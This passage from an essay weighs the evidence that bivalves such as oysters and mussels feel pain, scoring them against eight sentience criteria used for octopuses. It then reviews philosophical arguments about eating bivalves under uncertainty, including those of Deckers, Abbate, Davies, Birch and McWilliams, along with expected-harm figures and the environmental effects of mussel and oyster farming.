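Neither review rated bivalves, so the bivalve verdicts in the table come from applying the criteria informally. "Untested" means the studies described above don't settle the matter, though other work might. The octopus column shows how confident Schnell and colleagues are that octopuses meet each criterion.

| Criterion | Octopuses | Bivalves | Reason for the bivalve verdict |
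|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Very high | Met, by inference | Other molluscs, including sea slugs, have them |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Very high | Untested | Ganglia coordinate movement, but may not combine different senses |
| 3. Integrated nociception | High | Untested | The clam recordings came from an organ that detects chemicals, not from nociceptors |
| 4. Analgesia | High | Untested | Injury raises morphine, but that doesn't show that morphine changes behaviour |
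| 5. Motivational trade-offs | Medium | Untested | Mussels vary how long they stay shut, which an adjustable reflex might explain |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Very high | Untested | Faunalytics knows of no published description of how bivalves respond to wounds |
| 7. Sophisticated associative learning | Very high | Untested | Schotanus and colleagues found very limited evidence of any learning |
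| 8. Analgesia preference | Medium | Untested | None of the experiments offered an injured bivalve a painkiller |

The first verdict follows Schnell and colleagues' reasoning about nautiluses. Nobody had recorded nociceptors in a nautilus, but molluscs with much simpler nervous systems have them, so nautiluses very probably do too. The inference is a little weaker for oysters, because part of the case for cephalopods is that a soft, mobile animal can escape once it has detected harm, and an adult oyster can't move away.

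Some biologists might say that bivalves fail the second criterion. Schnell and colleagues have low confidence that even nautiluses meet it, although a nautilus has a brain with several lobes and a mussel has only ganglia. If a "brain region" has to be part of a brain, bivalves fail both the second and third criteria. If any cluster of neurons that combines information from several senses counts, their ganglia might qualify, and researchers could test this experimentally.

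On the fourth, octopuses have opioid-like substances too, but Schnell and colleagues did not count that as enough. They were persuaded because lidocaine stopped injured octopuses from grooming the wound and made injured cuttlefish groom it less. Giving the mussel's morphine more weight would hold mussels to a lower standard than octopuses.

Faunalytics states flatly that bivalves don't tend their injuries. This seems to be the best evidence against pain in bivalves, but it is limited because an oyster has no limb to tend a wound with. Squid do have arms, and they don't tend their wounds either. An injured squid instead becomes more sensitive over its whole body, and its nerves can go on firing for at least a day. Schnell and colleagues treat the lack of wound tending in squid as a gap in the evidence, not as a sign that squid feel no pain. Electrode recordings could show whether an injured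 oyster does anything similar.

Evidence may come soonest on the learning criterion. Schotanus and colleagues list a 2022 study by Selbach and colleagues on whether mussels can learn to fear parasites. Clear evidence that they can would be interesting but might not be enough, since people can form simple associations without being aware of them. Learning to link two events with a gap between them is more closely tied to awareness in humans, so it is stronger evidence.

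With one criterion met, bivalves would score the same as nautiluses, whose sentience the 2026 review calls unknown. That doesn't make the two equally likely to feel pain, because nautiluses have a more complex brain and, in one experiment, learned to extend their tentacles at a flash of blue light that had come with food. The equal scores mostly show how little we can learn from the method about animals that few people have studied. A low score isn't evidence that oysters feel pain or that they feel nothing.

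Some of the tests are also harder for an animal that stays in one place. Researchers could let an injured scallop choose between two chambers, as Crook did with octopuses, but an oyster can't move to the one with the anaesthetic. It can close its shell, which Charifi and colleagues have shown how to measure. An experimenter could play a quiet tone, wait, then apply something harmful, and see whether oysters learn to close during the wait.

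## What to do while the doubt remains: arguments from 2009 to 2026

Nobody has shown whether an oyster can learn to close before harm arrives, so people have to decide what to eat without knowing. Philosophers disagree about how likely bivalves are to feel anything and how much a small likelihood should matter.

### Deckers on awareness in simple animals

In 2009 the ethicist Jan Deckers challenged the view that simple animals such as molluscs lack awareness. In *Animal (De)liberation* (2016), he argues more fully that nobody can rule out sentience in bivalves. Their ganglia let them act as integrated individuals. Mussels release substances resembling those that mammals produce when apparently in pain, and they shut quickly when they detect toxic chemicals. Scallops swim away from starfish. Deckers grants that none of this proves pain, but he says evasive behaviour doesn't prove pain in any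 other animal either, and he asks why some scientists treat it as a sign of sentience in some species and not in others.

One answer is that flexible behaviour, not escape, is the persuasive evidence. Under the criteria that researchers applied to octopuses and crabs, weighing a harm against a reward counts as evidence of sentience. Deckers himself describes shore crabs that change how they avoid one harmful stimulus depending on which others are present. This is better evidence than a closing shell, but it applies to crabs, and Deckers mistakenly classes mussels as crustaceans.

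In his 2009 paper, Deckers also disputes that plants lack awareness, and he discusses panexperientialism, the view that reality consists of things that have experiences. If beans have some awareness too, awareness alone can't be the reason to eat beans and spare oysters. Deckers still thinks it is worse to kill animals than plants, and says many people agree. He mentions that animals have far more control over their lives than plants do. That is true of cows, but an adult oyster has very little control over its life.

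### Abbate's charge of "kingdomism"

Abbate, in *Veganism, (Almost) Harm-Free Animal Flesh, and Nonmaleficence*, starts from the principle that causing unnecessary harm is wrong. A harm is morally necessary only if it serves an end important enough to justify it and there is no other way to reach that end. Pig and chicken farming fail this test because most people in rich countries can be healthy on plants, and the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify what the animals go through. But the argument covers only animals that can suffer. Abbate asks what morally relevant trait all animals have and all plants lack. She accuses vegans who can't name one but still refuse to eat any animal of "kingdomism", which means giving an animal serious moral consideration just because it belongs to the animal kingdom.

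Some vegans argue this way. Abbate quotes the activist Gary Yourofsky, who told people to leave mussels alone because no science book lists them as plants. The campaign group PETA UK also begins its answer about oysters by pointing out that they are animals, but it adds that people keep discovering that other species are more sensitive than they had realised. That is an argument about what oysters might feel, so it isn't kingdomism. Someone can use "animal" as a rough guide to what might be sentient without thinking that the label matters in itself.

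Abbate also states flatly that bivalves are not sentient, because they have no brains and only simple nervous systems. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, and she soon concedes that nobody can know for certain. She replies to people who would rather be cautious that they are being arbitrary unless they are equally cautious about plants. She says that plants release opioids when wounded, that painkillers alter their responses, and that some researchers say plants have nervous systems.

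The last claim uses the term too loosely, since plants send electrical signals but have no neurons. The opioids are a fairer comparison, because if they are weak evidence of pain in plants, they are also weak evidence of it in mussels. Abbate's best point, which Singer also made in discussing rodents, is that eating bivalves might do less harm than eating plants, even if bivalves are somewhat likelier to be sentient.

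### Davies's argument from rights

In the draft paper *Cows, crickets, and clams*, Davies (2018) uses the three animals to stand for categories. "Cows" certainly have capacities that matter morally, such as sentience or desires, "crickets" might have them, and "clams" are, as far as we know, extremely unlikely to have them.

Davies rejects the idea that we should always do whatever causes the least total harm. That principle would let a surgeon kill a healthy stranger and use his organs to save three patients. It might even require us to starve, since nearly every meal involves some animal deaths. He thinks animals have rights that rule out killing some to save more. He still considers it wrong to kill field animals during harvest, but as gross negligence rather than deliberate killing. He thinks we should press farmers to clear animals from their fields first, rather than kill cows instead.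 He admits that this argument is weaker for animals that farmers deliberately kill as pests.

His main opponent is the philosopher Bob Fischer, who argues that if we must harm either beings we know are sentient or beings that only might be, we should harm the second group. If an apparently empty trolley is rolling towards a person and you can divert it into a canyon, you should, even though someone might be hidden inside. Fischer thinks the argument also supports eating insects in place of some crops.

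Davies replies that the two doubts are different. We don't know whether anyone is in the trolley, but with the cricket, an individual is certainly there and will certainly die, and the doubt is whether it has moral status. He compares the cricket to a patient who seems to be permanently unconscious. He says we shouldn't kill the patient for organs, even if the chance that the patient is aware is no greater than the chance that someone is in the trolley. He calls the comparison imperfect, partly because the patient was once undeniably someone who mattered. That difference is important for mussels, because we don't know that any mussel has ever cared about its life.

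Davies allows people to eat animals in the "clams" category. He thinks it is enough to be very confident that an animal lacks every feature that matters, because certainty is too much to ask. But nobody has a duty to eat them, since a person could spare as many field animals by eating less or by choosing crops whose farming kills fewer.

Davies explains what follows if the dinner guest is very confident that mussels don't matter, but not whether she should be that confident. He does not claim to know which real animals belong in which category. Most of the criteria for sentience remain untested in mussels, so a cautious reader could class them as "crickets", and his argument would then count against eating them.

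### Birch's precautionary principle

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who led the review that used the eight criteria, has proposed a version of the precautionary principle that tells lawmakers how much evidence of sentience should be enough. In *Refining the precautionary framework*, Birch (2017) requires at least one statistically significant experimental result showing at least one credible indicator of sentience in an order, a biological group of many related species. If the order passes this test, animal welfare law should include cost-effective measures to protect its members. After critics objected to relying on a single indicator, he accepted that one indicator may sometimes justify urgent research instead of immediate protection.

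He does not count nociceptors alone as credible evidence. There must also be evidence that the animal combines information about harm with information from other sources. A trade-off between a harm and something the animal wants would qualify.

The evidence on bivalves described so far doesn't meet this bar. One good experiment could change the verdict for one order. Oysters, mussels and scallops belong to different orders, so a result for scallops wouldn't automatically protect oysters. Birch does allow lawmakers to extend protection to an order that is evolutionarily related to others that have met the bar. Octopuses are molluscs too, but their nervous systems differ so much from those of mussels that extending the inference to mussels would be hard to justify.

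Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, uses two categories. An animal is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people design precautions. An animal is an "investigation priority" if it doesn't meet that standard but more research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. His proposed candidates include octopuses, crabs and adult insects. His proposed investigation priorities include spiders, nematode worms, and gastropods, the group that contains snails and slugs. He puts bivalves on neither list.

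Bivalves' small nervous systems can't be the whole explanation, because nematodes have far fewer neurons and Birch warns against judging sentience by brain size. There is a reasonable case for making bivalves an investigation priority, because people farm them in huge numbers and most of the criteria are still untested. It is harder to say whether such research could plausibly lead to their recognition as sentience candidates. A sceptic who thinks a few ganglia can't support feeling would say no.

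Neither category would automatically rule out eating mussels. Birch proposes that companies that farm investigation priorities should need a licence, sign up to a code of good practice and, where necessary, pay for research. For candidates, he thinks it would be proportionate to ban slaughter methods that needlessly prolong suffering, such as boiling animals alive without stunning them first. Such a ban would affect mussels, which people usually cook alive. He wants citizens' panels to decide whether these measures are acceptable in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with how we treat other risks.

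### Abstaining on any doubt

In *Consider the Oyster* (2013), James McWilliams is more cautious. He liked oysters but gave them up, and he is waiting for definitive proof that they are not sentient, which he doubts will ever come.

Birch rejected a similar legal rule that would protect every animal until someone produced strong evidence that it wasn't sentient. He pointed out that there are no clear standards for such evidence. McWilliams's rule has the same problem, so in practice McWilliams has given up oysters for good. But he is giving up only a food he enjoyed, whereas a law would apply to whole industries. Birch says that the right standard of evidence depends on what it is used for, so a diner can reasonably be more careful than a legislature.

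Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues observe in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that almost everyone agrees we shouldn't take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering. What this principle requires depends on which risks are excessive. McWilliams seems to consider any risk he can't rule out excessive, given that plenty of other food is available. But he eats plants because he thinks they are clearly not sentient, and a reader who shares Deckers's doubts about plants couldn't follow McWilliams's rule and still eat anything.

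### Weighing expected harm

Someone could instead choose the meal with the least expected harm. The table below is an illustration, not an estimate. It counts killing one sentient chicken as 1 unit of harm and assumes that a chicken provides ten meals. "Weight" is how bad killing one of the animals would be compared with killing a chicken, if the animal is sentient. The last column multiplies the three before it.

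| Meal | Deaths per meal | Probability of sentience | Weight | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 25 mussels, low figures | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 25 mussels, high figures | 25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.25 |

The chicken meal is 36 times as bad as the mussels with the low figures, but the mussels are about 14 times as bad as the chicken with the high figures. The two meals are equally bad when the probability that mussels are sentient, multiplied by the weight, is 0.0036. For example, if killing a sentient mussel would be a tenth as bad as killing a chicken, the mussels become the worse meal once the probability passes 3.6 per cent.

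The threshold is surprisingly low because a bowl contains so many mussels. But the table counts only deaths. Including living conditions would make the chicken meal worse, since a chicken may spend weeks in a crowded shed, while a mussel on a rope lives much as it would in the wild.

The calculation makes the disagreement easier to see but can't settle it, because nobody knows the probability or the weight. It also has no minimum probability, so even a 1 per cent chance of sentience counts, and it can count for a lot when many mussels are involved. Under Birch's principle, by contrast, mussels get no protection until the evidence for their order meets the required standard. Davies would object to treating a possible violation of rights as a quantity to add up.

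### Field animals and plankton

The guest who refuses the mussels will probably eat plants instead of chicken, and growing plants kills animals too. *New Omnivorism* (Milburn and Bobier, 2022) examines arguments that, because of these deaths, concern for animals should lead us to eat some animal products. It cites Steven Davis's estimate that crop farming kills about 15 field animals per hectare each year, or 1.8 billion a year if all Americans ate only plants. For roughly 300 million people eating three meals a day, that is about 0.0055 deaths per meal. If a mouse has the same moral weight and probability of sentience as the chicken in the table, the expected harm of a plant meal is about 0.005.

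That is twice the low figure for mussels and 1/250 of the high one. The plant meal is therefore worse than the mussels only if mussels are very unlikely to feel anything or would matter very little if they did. The comparison also understates the harm of a mussel dinner, since 25 mussels aren't a whole meal and growing the grain for the bread served with them causes harm too.

Davis's estimate may be badly wrong. Milburn and Bobier say that nobody knows how many animals crop farming kills. They also note that some plant foods probably do more harm than the least harmful animal foods, so a vegan's argument may hold for one crop but not another. Beans from a field where the farmer poisons rodents might compare badly with oysters, while garden vegetables might not. Pesticides also kill enormous numbers of insects. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates, so including them could make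 the plant meal look much worse.

Other considerations favour plants over bivalves. According to Milburn and Bobier, Abbate has argued elsewhere that harvesting may not harm field animals overall, because many exist only thanks to the crops, live decent lives and die quickly. If so, her best reason for preferring bivalves to plants is much weaker. But Milburn and Bobier point out that the argument doesn't cover rodents that farmers poison on purpose, animals that die young and in pain, or fish that die from farm run-off.

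Mussels also kill animals when they feed on plankton. At Fishcount's springtime figure of about 120 tiny animals per mussel per day, 25 mussels would eat 3,000 a day, or 300,000 in 100 days. If each death counted for only three ten-millionths as much as a chicken's, the total would equal the chicken meal in the table. But many of these animals would otherwise have been eaten by something else, so a farm adds fewer deaths than its mussels cause. It seems reasonable to treat these deaths as a further source of doubt rather than a decisive objection to eating mussels.

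Counting very small animals can lead to strange conclusions. In 2025, Kat recommended canned oysters and mussels on the Effective Altruism Forum. Vasco Grilo replied that he thought buying beef would do more for animals. He guessed that soil nematodes, mites and springtails have bad lives, and he estimated that beef production reduces their numbers. He suggested that people could eat a little of the beef and throw the rest away. Grilo said he was very uncertain, and his conclusion depends almost entirely on a guess about the lives of animals that are even harder to understand than mussels.

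### Ropes, seabeds and dredges

Environmental arguments for eating bivalves apply best to farmed ones. Abbate describes bivalve farming as relatively sustainable, with minimal ecological impacts, and Cox makes a similar case for oysters. Neither argument depends on whether bivalves are sentient, so a person who is unsure could accept both.

How much farming disturbs the seabed depends on the method, however. Mussels grown on ropes hang in the water, and farmers harvest them by lifting the ropes, which barely touches the seabed. Farmers who grow bivalves on the bottom spread young ones over a plot, and many collect the crop with a dredge, a heavy frame and bag that a boat drags along the seabed. This is closer to wild dredging, although a farmer works the same plot repeatedly, while a fishing boat may cover new ground. Growing oysters in trays or bags avoids much of this disturbance. A guest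 therefore can't judge the effect on the seabed from a label that says only "farmed".

The 2025 forum debate also covered dredging. One commenter pointed to the barren-looking seabed that dredges leave behind in David Attenborough's film *Ocean*. The commenter also cited fishermen who say that dredging does far less damage on soft seabeds where boats have already dredged, and recalled the film's claim that habitats recover quickly once dredging stops. Both claims could be true, since a seabed that boats dredge every year may have little life left to damage but could recover if the dredging stopped.

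Wild bivalves aren't always a bad choice. Milburn and Bobier cite the journalist Melissa Kravitz, who says scallops and clams can be gathered sustainably. She also asks why people who avoid wild bivalves because the harvest harms other sea life will eat kelp from the same oceans. That objection is to the harvesting method, so it would also apply to a plant-based food gathered the same way.

### A simple rule or an explained exception

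A vegan might accept that mussels probably feel nothing and still refuse them because "no animals" is an easy rule to explain and follow. If she eats mussels, her host may reasonably wonder whether she eats prawns too. The rule also makes it harder for her to talk herself into eating other animals. People who want to eat something are good at finding reasons why it doesn't suffer, and they can always find another study or doubtful case.

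In the forum debate, one commenter suggested that scallops might be even better than mussels because they are larger, so fewer die for the same amount of protein, and possibly have simpler nervous systems. Another replied that scallops can swim, which gives them more use for pain. The first commenter then accepted that scallops seem to have the more developed nervous system. The exception had spread to a less suitable animal within a few comments. One reply was enough to correct it, but a person deciding alone in a restaurant might not get that reply.

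Zabel (2015), in *The case for eating oysters*, denies that ethical eating is about having lots of rules or an annoying diet. On this view, an exception can make the purpose of veganism clearer. If a guest says that she eats mussels because they probably can't suffer but refuses eggs because hens can, her host learns why she is vegan, whereas if she refuses both because they come from animals, the host may think veganism is a kind of taboo. But someone who sees a self-described vegan eating mussels and doesn't hear the explanation may conclude that vegans make exceptions when it suits them. Milburn and Bobier avoid that confusion by reserving "vegan" for people who eat no animal products, while accepting that a diet with a few exceptions could be just as good or better.

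An exception for bivalves may also help some people stay close to a vegan diet. Abbate thinks ostroveganism is more manageable than veganism and that its supporters should say so. In the forum debate, a vegan who struggles to absorb iron from plants endorsed Kat's recommendation. Tomasik, who is wary of eating large numbers of invertebrates, thinks bivalves are plausibly an acceptable risk if they significantly help someone avoid going back to eating chicken. This is a good reason only for people who would otherwise give up their vegan diet.
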